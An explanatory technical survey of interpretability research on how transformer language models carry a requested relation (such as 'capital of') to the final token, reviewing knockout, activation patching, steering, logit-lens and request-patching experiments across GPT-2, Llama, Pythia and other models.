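# How language models carry the requested relation to the final token

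## How a model completes a factual prompt, and how its internal states are tested

A language model is a neural network that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. A model trained on enough text can complete many factual statements. For example, given the prompt "The capital of France is", it puts most of the probability on "Paris". The prompt contains a subject, which is the thing it is about (France), and a relation, which is the kind of fact requested about the subject (capital of). Together they determine the attribute, which is the answer (Paris). Some papers call the subject an "entity" or "argument", and the relation a "request", "task" or "function".

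The model computes its prediction only from the state at the last position of the prompt, called the final token. Here that token is "is", which has nothing to do with capitals, so some part of the state there must come to specify that the answer should be a capital and not a language or a currency. That part is the relation code, whatever form it takes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies the computations inside trained networks, have asked how the code gets to the final token, how deep in the network it starts to determine the output, whether a single vector can represent it, and whether it selects Paris from everything the network stores about France. Nearly all their evidence comes from short prompts with short answers, tested on models with publicly downloadable weights and up to 70 billion parameters.

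### From prompt to prediction

The models are decoder-only transformers. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, here the five words The, capital, of, France and is. The model looks up a vector for each token and passes the row of vectors through a stack of layers. There are 48 layers in the largest GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, and 28 in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion. Each layer has an attention part and a feedforward part, and both add their output to what is already there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the update at position i as

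x_i(l) = x_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l)

where x_i(l) is the vector at that position after layer l, a_i(l) is the output of the attention part and m_i(l) the output of the feedforward part. (The formula leaves out some normalisation steps.)

This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, but that every layer reads from and adds to. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. A relation code written at layer 10 can therefore still be present at layer 30, long after the model last used it. This is one reason why finding the code at a given layer is weak evidence about what it does there.

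The feedforward part treats each position separately, so only attention moves information between positions. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. For the token "is", a head computes a query vector from the state at "is", and a key vector and a value vector from the state at each position it can read. It takes the dot product of the query with every key and converts the results into weights that sum to one. It then averages the value vectors using those weights and adds a projection of the average to the stream at "is". A mask limits each position to reading from itself and the positions before it, so "is" can read from "capital" and "France", but "capital" cannot read from "France".

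After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final token by a fixed unembedding matrix. This gives a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

To see what the final token has to receive, it helps to vary the prompt. Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, uses a set of four cases that will serve throughout:

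| | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| capital | Paris | Tokyo |
| language | French | Japanese |

The prompts "The capital of France is", "The language of France is" and the same two for Japan all end in "is", and the vector that enters the first layer at that token is identical in all four. The vector that leaves the last layer has to produce a different word for each prompt, so attention must have brought in all of the difference from earlier tokens. It must bring in information about both the country and the relation, because the country alone would not distinguish Paris from French, and the relation alone would not distinguish Paris from Tokyo.

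The relation may not reach the final token as a separate item. In "The capital of France is", the subject comes after the relation, so the state at "France" can already contain information from "capital". The model could in principle work out "Paris" at that position and send only the answer to "is", in which case the final token would never encode the relation. The architecture also allows the model to bring the relation and subject to "is" separately and combine them there.

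Geva and colleagues proposed a three-step account that most later work takes as its starting point. First, the early layers, mainly their feedforward parts, enrich the state at the subject's last token until it encodes many facts about the subject. For example, decoding GPT-2's state for "Iron Man" into words gives Marvel, Avenger, armor and Stark, among others. Second, information about the relation propagates to the final token. Third, attention heads in the upper layers extract the attribute by using the final token's state to query the enriched subject state and copying over the fact that fits. On this account, the relation code exists before the answer and helps select it.

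Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, all of which the model completed correctly, so their account describes successful recall in two fairly old models. When they zeroed ten consecutive early feedforward updates at the subject in GPT-2, the share of subject-related words in the subject's state fell by about 88%, compared with less than 30% when they zeroed attention updates instead. But *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention also matters a good deal in Qwen models and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) still call the overall picture canonical, but they note work that finds several mechanisms adding up at the subject, relation and final positions rather than a single sequence of steps.

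### Blocking, replacing, adding and decoding

Attention knockout tests whether information passes along a particular route. The experimenter sets the mask between two positions to minus infinity at chosen layers, which makes the attention weight zero, and measures how far the probability of the correct answer falls. In the example, one would stop "is" from attending to "capital" and check whether the probability of "Paris" falls. Geva and colleagues, who introduced the method in this form, block a window of neighbouring layers at a time, nine in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, because information can still pass between the two positions at layers before or after a single blocked layer. Even with a window, "is" can still get the relation indirectly from "France" if "France" has already taken in information from "capital".

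Activation patching replaces a state instead of cutting a connection. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) describe the procedure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Researchers run the model on one prompt (the donor) and save its internal states. They then run it on another prompt (the receiver), overwriting a chosen state with the saved one, and see how the output changes. Other papers call this an interchange intervention. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write it as M(x | A ← A(x′)), the output of model M on prompt x when component A takes the value it had on prompt x′.

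A patch can only reveal something about the ways in which the two prompts differ, so the choice of prompts determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the final-token state from "The language of France is" replaces the one in "The capital of France is", and the output changes from Paris to French. The state may have carried the relation, or it may have carried the word "French", already worked out. Agarwal separates these possibilities by changing both the relation and the subject, with "The language of Japan is" as the donor prompt. If the output is now French, the donor's relation has combined with the receiver's subject. If it is Japanese, the patch carried over the donor's finished answer, and if it is Paris, the patch had no effect on the answer. Tokyo would mean that the subject had moved and the relation had not.

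Steering adds a vector to a state and leaves the rest of the state in place. The state h becomes h + αv, where v is a direction and α is the strength. To change the requested relation from capital to language, a natural v is the average final-token state on language prompts minus the average on capital prompts. Adding v to the state at "is" in "The capital of Japan is" should change the answer from Tokyo to Japanese. Agarwal builds relation directions in roughly this way, from pairs of prompts that share a subject, and uses random directions as the control. The experimenter chooses α, and a large enough value can push the state outside the range the model produces by itself.

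The logit lens reads a model's internal state without changing the computation. It applies the model's own output step to the state at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist (2020) introduced the method in a blog post, *interpreting GPT*, and applied it to GPT-2, whose output step turns a vector of 1,600 numbers into scores for 50,257 tokens. Very early layers often gave nonsense, but later ones gave plausible guesses that converged on the final prediction, often well before the last layer. Applying the lens to the state at "is" in successive layers of the France prompt shows at what depth "Paris" becomes the highest-scoring token.

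The lens works as well as it does because all layers add to the same running sum, and it fails where they write in a format that the output step does not share. nostalgebraist warned that the lens shows only some of what a state contains. This is a serious limit here, since a relation code need not resemble a word. Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) later refined the method with the Jacobian lens, which first multiplies the state by a matrix describing how a small change at that layer shifts the final state, on average over many texts. The ordinary logit lens is the special case in which this matrix leaves the state unchanged. The two lenses agree closely in the last several layers but differ in earlier ones, where the Jacobian lens still gives readable words.

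The same vectors can also be used to change the model's answers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers swapped the lens vector for "France" with the one for "China" at every position across a band of middle layers. The same swap made the model give China's capital, language or continent, depending on which the prompt asked for. Across sixteen such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap made the correct new answer the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. This is some evidence, from a much larger model than most of this research uses, that subject and relation are separable inside the network. But nearly half the trials failed even at double strength, mostly where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens before the swap.

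### Decodable, sufficient, necessary

The claim that a state "represents the relation" can mean that the relation can be decoded from the state, that inserting the state elsewhere is enough to change the output, or that the model needs the state in ordinary use. In practice, a state can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others, and papers easily confuse them. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half can be read as claiming more than their methods support.

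Decoding usually relies on a probe, a small classifier trained on internal states. Popovič and Färber trained linear probes on what each attention head adds at the position just before the answer. After five examples of each of five relations, the probes identified the correct relation 90 to 91% of the time in four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 20% for guessing. The relation can therefore be decoded from these states, but a probe that separates "capital" prompts from "language" prompts may just be detecting that the next word is a city. In that case, the relation would be a by-product of the answer and not a cause of it.

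A model doesn't necessarily use the information a probe can find in it. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) decodes nesting depth, distance, and the bracket on top of the stack from transformers trained on bracket sequences. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the top of the stack destroyed it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) gives a similar result for a probe that detects truthfulness in a language model. The features best aligned with the probe aren't necessarily the ones that drive the model's answers.

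In the Anthropic study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish and one of four tasks: name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a sentence in another language. The word "Spanish" appeared in its Jacobian-lens readouts in all four. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in lens coordinates changed the language it named and changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but had no effect on the other two tasks. The model plainly used the language of the passage when it continued in fluent Spanish, so it must have drawn on a part of its state that the swap didn't change. Similarly, a relation could be decodable at the final token and needed for the answer without the model using the decodable copy.

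A probe's failure to decode information from a state is also weak evidence that the model doesn't use that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and found middle-layer states that changed the model's count when patched, although probes recovered hardly any count information from them.

Patching and steering test whether an internal state is sufficient to change the answer. If inserting a state changes the answer from Paris to French, that state is enough to redirect the model at that layer and in that receiver, with France still available at its own position. How much this shows depends on the layer. After the last layer only the output step remains, so replacing the whole final-token state must reproduce the donor's answer, however the model arrived at it. Patches at middle layers, and patches that move much less than the whole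 state, are more informative. For steering, Joshi and colleagues add that a vector which reliably changes the output can be used to control the behaviour, but the model's own computation may not use it. The vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut.

To test whether a state is necessary, one removes information from it and checks whether the answer fails. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching from a prompt that differs in the relevant respect, because setting a state to zero can damage much else. Even then, if "Paris" disappears and "French" does not replace it, the patch may have removed the relation or just disrupted the model. A useful control is to patch from "The capital of Japan is" at the same middle layer. If the state encodes the relation but not yet the answer, the model should still answer "Paris".

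Redundancy is the harder problem. The relation might reach "is" by two routes, directly from "capital" and indirectly through "France". If either route is enough, the model still predicts "Paris" when an experimenter blocks one, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the blocked route carries nothing. If the model needs both, restoring only one doesn't bring back "Paris", so a test of sufficiency misses that route. Heimersheim and Nanda describe these cases as OR and AND gates, and real networks contain both. Some attention heads also take over when an experimenter disables others, making up about 70% of the lost effect in one estimate, so a disabled component can look far less important than it normally is.

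Facts about the subject show the same redundancy. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B for the smallest sets of layers that must process a subject before the model can give the right attribute. For most facts, they found at least one alternative set that also worked, deeper and longer than the one the model normally uses. Removing any layer from such a set stops that set from working, yet the model may not need the set at all. Joshi and colleagues conclude that an average effect over many prompts never establishes necessity for a particular prompt. That standard is probably too strict for everyday use, and they regard testing both removal and insertion as a practical step towards it.

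## How relation words reach the final token

In Geva and colleagues' three-step account, the relation reaches the final token before information about the subject does. The evidence for this order comes mainly from attention knockout. Knockout provides good evidence that the words around the subject are important early on in GPT-2 and GPT-J, but weaker evidence about the relation itself, because the method also picks up effects unrelated to relations.

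### Blocking the words around the subject

In each attention head, the weights come from

A = softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

where Q and K contain the query and key vectors, d is their length and M is the mask. When a knockout sets an entry of M to minus infinity, the softmax gives the blocked position no weight and scales up the remaining weights until they sum to one again.

Geva and colleagues divide the prompt into three groups. In "The capital of France is", the groups are the subject (France), the final token (is) and all the other tokens (The, capital, of). For one group at a time, they stop the final token from reading that group in every head within a window of consecutive layers. GPT-2's window is nine layers wide, so centring it on layer 20 affects layers 16 to 24. Everything else runs as usual, so "France" can still read from "capital". They then calculate the relative change in the probability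 of "Paris", (P̃ − P)/P, where P is the normal probability and P̃ is the new one. Moving the window through the network gives one curve per group.

The prompts come from CounterFact, a collection of factual statements that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. Geva and colleagues identify an answer by its first token, which for Washington may be only "Wash".

Blocking the final token from reading the subject in the middle-upper layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 60% (for example, from 0.5 to 0.2). Blocking it from reading the other words lowered the probability by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. In GPT-2, almost all the subject information came from the subject's last token. Letting the final token read only that part of the subject usually preserved the prediction, but letting it read only an earlier part lowered the prediction's probability by 50 to 100%.

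Blocking "is" from reading "capital" at layers 5 to 13 lowers the probability, even though "is" can still read it from layer 14 onwards. This suggests that reading the word later doesn't fully make up for missing it earlier. But, as with patching, the fall could come from a general disturbance rather than a missing relation.

Geva and colleagues also use "relation" broadly, for every token outside the subject except the last. In the France prompt, it covers "The" and "of" as well as "capital". In "Beats Music is owned by", it covers "is" and "owned" but not "by", which helps express the relation but is the final token. The experiment therefore can't show that the drop comes from the one word that names the relation.

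### The first position

Comparing prompts with different word orders is one way to check how the relation reaches the final token, because word order determines which routes exist. In "Beats Music is owned by", the subject comes first and can't attend to later words, so its state contains nothing about ownership and the relation has to come from the words after it. In "The capital of France is", "capital" comes before "France", so the relation can also reach the final token through "France". Blocking the relation words should therefore be less harmful in the second prompt.

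Geva and colleagues found that blocking the final token from attending to the non-subject words lowered the probability of the answer more when the relation came before the subject, and that the effect was spread over all the layers. The effect of blocking the subject stayed in the same range of layers in both orders. They suggest that the cause is a bias towards the first position. Blocking attention to the first token usually lowers the probability of the answer a good deal, whatever that token is, and in a prompt that starts with the relation, it is one of the non-subject words.

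Later work has explained much of this bias. Many transformers give a large share of their attention to the first position regardless of its content, a pattern called an attention sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) studied it in the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers, using 300 extracts of 40 tokens each from ordinary text, maths problems and code. In layers 4 to 11, tokens in the second half of an extract gave the first position 56% of their attention on average. This attention depended on the first token's positional encoding. Replacing that encoding with the second position's cut the figure to under 2%, while setting the token's word embedding to zero made almost no difference.

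This model adds the same learned constant, or bias, to every token's query. The first feedforward layer turns the encoding of position 1 into a vector with very large values in a few coordinates, and the resulting keys line up with the bias. The first position therefore gets a high score from every later token. Setting the query biases to zero more than halved the effect. Models without such biases also have attention sinks, so the cause must differ between architectures.

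This matters for knockout because the remaining weights have to sum to one. A head that gives 56% of its attention to the first position has 44% left for everything else. If a knockout blocks the first position, the softmax multiplies those other weights by about 2.3, and the head adds a much larger mixture of the other tokens' values to the final token than it normally would. The probability of "Paris" could fall for this reason alone, even if "The" carried no information about capitals. (The 56% is an average from a much smaller model than the ones Geva and colleagues tested, so the factor is only a rough guide.)

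*Lost in the Middle* (2025) gives some direct evidence that the first position is a special case. In a recall task, disrupting GPT-2 Small's attention to the first token harmed recall across the whole sequence, whereas disrupting attention to an ordinary position harmed recall at that position and the ones next to it.

Geva and colleagues repeated their experiment without ever blocking the first position. The largest drop in probability from blocking the subject shrank from 60% to 40%. In GPT-J, blocking the non-subject words at layers 5 to 20 had lowered the probability by about 20%, but now lowered it by less than 5%, so most of the apparent effect of the relation at those layers came from the first position. The effect of blocking the non-subject words still peaked at earlier layers than the effect of blocking the subject.

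### Windows and leakage

Geva and colleagues tried window widths of 1, 5, 9, 13, 17 and 21 layers and found the same overall pattern, except that blocking the non-subject words at a single layer of GPT-2 produced no noticeable change. They suggest that the model processes the relation over several layers, but redundancy between layers would give the same result.

A wider window blocks more of the redundant routes, but it also makes the timing less precise and disturbs the model more. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, found that GPT-2's dependence on the first token is barely visible with a one-layer window and grows as the window widens. So a window wide enough to reveal the relation's effect also enlarges the first-token effect, which can be mistaken for it. A fixed width also covers a larger share of a shallower model. Nine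 layers are less than a fifth of the largest GPT-2, but 37.5% of a model with 24 layers.

Geva and colleagues list leakage among the limitations of their method, and no choice of window can prevent it. For example, blocking the connection at layers 20 to 28 doesn't remove information about "capital" that entered the residual stream at "is" at layer 5. Blocking relation words in the upper layers may therefore have a weak effect only because the transfer is over, and the final token could still be using the relation there. Geva and colleagues reply that the connections they found to be critical are critical even if information leaks elsewhere. That is a fair defence of the drops they observed, but it doesn't show whether the final token uses the relation in layers where blocking caused no drop.

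They also ran an analysis without blocking anything. At each layer and position, they calculated how sensitive the predicted token's logit is to the state there (the gradient) and multiplied this, number by number, by the state. The length of the resulting vector is that position's score, scaled so that the scores at each layer sum to one. For "Beats Music is owned by", the score of "owned" was substantial only in the first few layers. The subject kept a high score until deep into the network, while the final position's score grew until it held nearly all the total at the last layer. Averaged over all prompts, the words after the subject again mattered mainly in the first few layers, and the subject mattered until about two thirds of the way through the network.

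This is evidence of an early transfer, and the method avoids the side effects of closing the first position. It also covers indirect routes, since the gradient at "owned" reflects every later path from that state to the output. But a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, which may differ from the effect of removing a word's contribution entirely. The scores are also shares of a total, so the share of "owned" can fall only because another position's score rises.

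### Other models

The early dependence on relation words is clearest in the GPT-2 family. Endy and colleagues used 672 CounterFact facts that all their main models completed correctly. In separate runs, they blocked the final token's attention to the subject, the relation, the first token and itself. In GPT-2 models of 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters, blocking the relation did the most damage in the very early layers and gradually less after that. They also tested Llama 3 and Mistral models, but they don't list early dependence on the relation among the features common to all these transformers. The features they do list are late flow from the subject, little effect from blocking the final token's attention to itself and, in nearly all of the models, a strong first-position effect.

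The experimenters made the same measurements on Mamba models, which use a recurrent state-space design in place of standard attention. They could still compute an equivalent of the attention matrix and use it to block one token's influence on another. The Mamba models also received subject information in the late-intermediate layers, but depended on relation words only in the later layers. So a language model can complete these prompts without transferring the relation early, and the timing in GPT-2 probably reflects its architecture or training.

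In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the loose "relation" group by marking the relation words by hand. For example, they blocked only "currency" in "The official currency of Brazil is called the". None of the marked words comes first in their English example prompts, so the first-position effect shouldn't inflate the results for the relation. In Llama 3.2 3B, blocking either the subject or the relation over a six-layer window caused large drops in layers 10 to 20, for both English and non-English prompts. The logit lens results fit this range. At layer 16, the top word at the final token was the relation word or a close equivalent in 43% of English prompts.

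In this model, then, the two transfers overlap, and the relation arrives well after the first few layers. Because this experiment marks fewer words, however, it would miss an early transfer through neighbouring words. With only "currency" blocked, the final token can still read from "of", whose state may already contain information from "currency". Geva and colleagues would have blocked that transfer.

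The order is also less clear-cut in multilingual models. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) blocked attention to all non-subject tokens in XGLM (7.5 billion parameters), EuroLLM (9 billion) and mT5 (3.7 billion), using windows of about 18% of the layers. mT5 has a separate encoder for the prompt, so the researchers instead blocked the decoder's attention to the encoder. In XGLM the drop was largest in the early layers, but the non-subject words still mattered through the last layers. In EuroLLM and mT5 the drop peaked once in the early layers and again in the later ones. The late peak may not come from the relation, since the non-subject words of a Spanish prompt also indicate that the answer should be in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues conclude that the path of the relation information can't be determined from knockout alone.

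The detour through the subject is a large part of the difficulty, and Popovič and Färber's probes give some idea of its size. When the probes used only what the attention heads brought from the subject's last token, instead of from every position, accuracy fell from about 90% to about 65%, still far above chance. So the subject's last token supplies information that helps identify the relation, but the other positions add a good deal more. The 65% is itself hard to interpret, because it may come from relation information stored at the subject, from the attribute that the heads are already copying, or just from some relations applying to people and others to places.

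### Restoring states at the relation words

In causal tracing, another method from Meng and colleagues, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of some words so that the model no longer gives the answer, then restores one internal state or output from the clean run. The resulting gain in the answer's probability is that state's indirect effect. The method is a form of activation patching, with the clean prompt as donor and the noisy one as receiver. As Geva and colleagues point out, causal tracing tests where the information needed for the answer is located, while knockout tests where information moves.

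Meng and colleagues added the noise to the subject. In *Relation Also Knows*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) added it to the relation tokens instead, then restored the outputs of feedforward or attention layers at one position at a time. They used 1,000 facts for GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and also tested GPT-J and Llama 2 7B. The table gives the average indirect effect across layers, in percentage points of probability.

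| Restored position | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation words before the subject | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Last subject token | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| First relation token after the subject | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Last relation token | 2.23 | 3.15 | 0.06 |

The effect is almost entirely at the last relation token in the two GPT models. That position also ranks first in Llama 2, but 0.06 points is so small that it provides little support. In GPT-2 XL, feedforward outputs from the early to the middle-late layers have a strong effect, so the relevant processing at this position spans much of the network.

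Liu and colleagues conclude that only the state at the last relation token matters for the relation, but in their prompts this is also the last token of the input. In "The capital of France is", they would count "The capital of" as words before the subject and "is" as the last relation token. Every route to the prediction ends at "is", so restoring clean outputs there would have a large effect whether it brought back the relation, the finished answer or a mixture of both. The noise also corrupts "is" itself, so some of the effect may come from repairing that damage.

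The tiny effect at words like "capital" suggests that processing there adds little to what the word's embedding already provides. It doesn't show that these words contribute nothing, because restoring the output of a few layers at "capital" leaves the noise in its embedding and in the other relation words. The small role of processing at these words fits another finding by Geva and colleagues, that outdated, early-layer states harm attribute extraction less at the non-subject words than at the subject. Relation words seem to need little processing before the final token can use them.

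Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) used a similar design in *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?* and did find large effects at the relation words. When they added noise to the relation tokens of 1,207 facts in GPT-2 XL, indirect effects were high at those tokens in the early layers and at the final token in the last layers. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Wei and colleagues restored whole hidden states as well as the outputs of separate layers. Restoring the whole state at "capital" in an early layer is nearly the same as putting the clean word back into the prompt, so it should help the model a great deal. That effect is evidence that the model needs the word, but it reveals little about where the relation goes next.

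The position of the last relation token seems to matter more than the word itself. A prompt that ends in "stars in" can't distinguish the two explanations, because its final token is also the relation's preposition. *Dynamic Weight Grafting* (2025), a study of facts that models learned in fine-tuning, separates them with question-and-answer prompts whose final token is neither a relation word nor its preposition. The last token was still responsible for retrieving the fact.

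## Moving a request from one prompt to another

If the state at the final token specifies the request, copying that state into another prompt should move the request with it. Attention knockout can't test this because it only removes information. Variengien and Winsor's test, request-patching, replaces the whole final-token state at layer L in a receiver prompt x2 with the corresponding state from a donor prompt x1. The remaining layers then process the donor's state at the final position and the receiver's states at all earlier positions.

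Suppose the donor prompt contains a story about Alice in London and a request for the city, while the receiver prompt contains a story about Bob in Paris and a request for the main character. If R is the request and C is the text it applies to, with subscript 1 for the donor and 2 for the receiver, then R1(C2) is the answer to the donor's request in the receiver's text, which is Paris.

| Answer after the patch | In symbols | Direct reading |
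|---|---|---|
| Bob | R2(C2) | The patch did not change the answer |
| Paris | R1(C2) | The donor's request replaced the receiver's, and the model applied it to the receiver's story |
| London | R1(C1) | The patch carried over whatever settled the donor's answer |

"Paris" is the informative result because the word appears nowhere in the donor prompt and the receiver's question doesn't ask for a city, so the model must have combined information from the two prompts. The receiver's question also remains at its usual positions, where later layers could read it. If the model still answers "Paris", those layers rely on the request at the final token.

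"Bob" is weaker evidence than it looks. The donor's state may already have contained the request, but the layers after L could have read the receiver's question again and overwritten it. A transplant can therefore only succeed once the final token has more or less finished reading the question. (A fourth answer, "Alice", would mean that the donor's story had moved without its request. Variengien and Winsor didn't measure it.)

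### Fifteen tasks and eighteen models

Variengien and Winsor needed prompts with interchangeable parts to run this test on many kinds of request, so they built ORION, a collection of 15 tasks in six areas: question answering, translation, factual recall, variable binding, completing a repeated pattern (induction) and type hints in code. They describe each text as a small table and each request as a lookup in it. For example, the table for one story lists Valencia as the city, Christopher as the main character and veterinarian as his job. The question "What is the city of the story?" then means "select the name where the role is city". Within a task, every request has an answer in every text, no two requests share an answer in the same text, and every answer is a single token.

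They tested 18 models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Falcon and Llama 2 families, with 125 million to 70 billion parameters. For each model and task, they patched 100 randomly drawn pairs of prompts at every layer. The scoring has to allow for pairs in which both prompts ask the same question, because the expected answer is then the same whether or not the patch moves the request. The first author, Alexandre Variengien, explains in a blog post that zero on their scale is the probability expected from a model that answers a random question about the text, which is one third if there are three possible questions. The top of the scale is the model's average probability for the correct answer without a patch.

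The detailed results are for Pythia-2.8b, a 32-layer model, on questions about stories. All of these prompts end with "The answer is" and an opening quotation mark. This shared ending matters because prompts in another version of the task end in phrases such as "The story takes place in", which reveal the kind of answer by themselves.

Patches before layer 13 had no effect, and the model gave the receiver's answer with its full normal probability. At layers 15 and 16, the model answered the donor's question about the receiver's story, as accurately as it answers ordinary prompts. After layer 27, it gave the donor's answer with more than 80% of the normal probability. (The paper's written definitions of the boundary layers have the first and last of these answers the wrong way round, but its figure and its description of the results agree on this order.)

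The accuracy of the combined answer jumped from 0 to 100% between layers 14 and 15. Variengien and Winsor think the model probably interprets the question mostly at the question's own positions over several layers, rather than at layer 15, and that attention then copies the result to the final token. In his blog post, Alexandre Variengien describes the best layer for patching as an interface between understanding the request and retrieving the answer.

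A jump at layer 15 is compatible with the knockout experiments on GPT-2, where the words around the subject mattered most in early layers, because the two methods measure different things. Knockout detects the layers at which information needed for the prediction moves to the final token. A transplant works only once the receiving prompt's own question can no longer override the patch. The models and prompts also differ, so the layer numbers aren't comparable.

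Most of the other models showed the same pattern. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, a patch at the best layer gave the combined answer at least 70% of its normal probability, and in 56 it gave more than 90%. Variengien and Winsor included only combinations in which the model answered more than 70% of ordinary prompts correctly. Choosing the best layer for each combination inflates these figures slightly, but a model is very unlikely to produce the combined answer this often by chance. On the question-answering task, the effect also covered a wide span of layers, from roughly 40 to 80% of each model's depth. Llama 2 70B was unusual in that its best layers for all tasks fell between 39 and 43, out of 80.

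The researchers also scored the three predicted answers together to test a simple two-step model in which the network first processes the request and then applies it to the text. The score exceeded 85% in 91 of the 106 combinations. This is limited evidence for the model, because two of the three predictions are nearly guaranteed at the first and last layers, and the score depends on an 80% threshold that they chose arbitrarily.

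### Different wordings and word orders

A transplant between prompts with the same layout might move a feature of the layout instead of the request. To check this, Variengien and Winsor mixed three question-answering templates, one of which puts the question before the story. The model still followed the donor's request. They conclude that the state reflects the meaning of the question rather than its surface form.

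Changing the order of the story and the question is a demanding test because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. If the question comes last, its tokens can attend to the whole story, and the model could find the answer's location before any information reaches the final token. If the question comes first, its tokens can't attend to the story, but the story's tokens can attend to the question. A request that still works after being moved between the two orders can't depend on either arrangement alone. However, the published score is an average over random pairs, and only a little under half of them should differ in whether the question comes first, so transfer between the two orders could be somewhat weaker than the average suggests.

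The failures were in the induction task. Its prompts contain a repeated pattern such as "A: Z, B: K, A: Z, B:", and the request is to find what followed B earlier, so the model should continue with K. In the larger models, no layer reliably gave the combined answer. Variengien and Winsor suggest, but didn't test, that large models perform this simple task redundantly, with some components still copying "B" to the final token while others are already looking up what followed it. No layer would then contain the complete request but not yet the answer. If they are right, the failures occur because the two steps overlap, not because the model lacks a representation of the request.

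An induction patch that worked shows that a request can include the item to look up. In the blog post, the donor is the pattern above and the receiver is "B: 3, C: E, B: 3, C:". The model would normally continue the receiver with E, but after the patch it continued with 3. A general instruction to repeat the earlier pattern would have left the answer at E, so the state must have carried the item to look up, B. In the terms used for France, B is closer to a subject than to a relation. What counts as the request in ORION therefore depends on how the experimenters divided each task, and success on one task doesn't show that a model separates relations from subjects. Patches that take the donor state from worked examples, to move a rule rather than an item, are a related but different test.

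### What the later layers do with a moved request

A patched model is in a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, so it might reach "Paris" through an abnormal computation. Variengien and Winsor investigated this in Pythia-2.8b by moving requests from prompts that ask for the character's name into prompts that ask for the season. As a control for each patched run, they wrote an ordinary prompt with the receiver's story followed by the donor's question.

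Patching at layer 16 gave the character's name an average probability of 0.69 and reduced the season's to almost zero. Without a patch, the model gave the correct name a probability of 0.85 on the donor prompts.

They then measured the direct effect of each attention head and feedforward layer, meaning its contribution to the answer's score that doesn't pass through any later component. They did this by replacing that contribution with the one from a prompt that asks a different question. In the patched runs, the important heads had direct effects that were on average 11% weaker than in the natural runs, and they attended 7% less to the answer. The feedforward contributions were about 5% stronger. Heads that had been copying the season stopped, and others began to copy the name.

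So the later layers handle a moved request much as they handle a natural one, at least on average. The match is looser for individual components, with about 57% of the top contributors shared between the patched run and its natural counterpart. Repeated measurements of the same prompt, using different comparison prompts, overlapped by 73 to 83%, so measurement noise explains some of the difference but probably not all of it.

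The heads involved also vary widely between ordinary prompts. On average, two prompts shared only 18% of their top contributors, and even prompts that ask for the city shared only 23%. Some heads copied only one particular city, such as Cusco or Valencia. The clean division between request and retrieval therefore holds for whole layers, but Variengien and Winsor found no fixed set of components that does the retrieving.

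They also tested whether the request acts only by directing attention. In the season prompts, they forced every head to attend to the story exactly as it did in the natural name prompts, without directly changing the final-token state. The name's probability reached only 0.14, compared with 0.69 for the full patch, so the request at the final token must affect more than attention. The heads contributed roughly as much to the name as in the natural runs, but the feedforward contributions were 26% weaker. The researchers speculate that the feedforward layers suppressed the name because the state still contained the request for a season.

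### A request or a pointer

The combined answer has another possible explanation. By the middle layers of the donor run, the model may have replaced the request with a pointer to the answer's position. If the city appears at the same position in both stories, that pointer also produces "Paris" in the receiver, so the three-outcome test can't distinguish the two explanations.

Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, separate them in Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that answers questions about images. Each image is a strip of panels, each containing a shape and a letter, and a typical question is "What is the letter inside the star?" The donor and receiver have different questions and different arrangements of shapes. Suppose the donor asks for the heart, which is in its fourth panel, while the receiver's heart is in its second. The model should give the letter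 in the receiver's second panel if the request moves, or the letter in the receiver's fourth panel if a pointer moves. Three other letters would indicate that there was no effect, that the donor's answer was copied, or that the donor's arrangement was transferred.

They patched the final token, a colon, at each of the model's 36 layers. When they patched layer 20 or earlier, the model still gave the receiver's answer in at least 99.6% of cases. At layers 23 to 29 it followed the donor's pointer, and from layer 30 it copied the donor's letter in at least 95% of cases. The model gave the answer that would indicate a moved request in at most 6.2% of cases at any layer.

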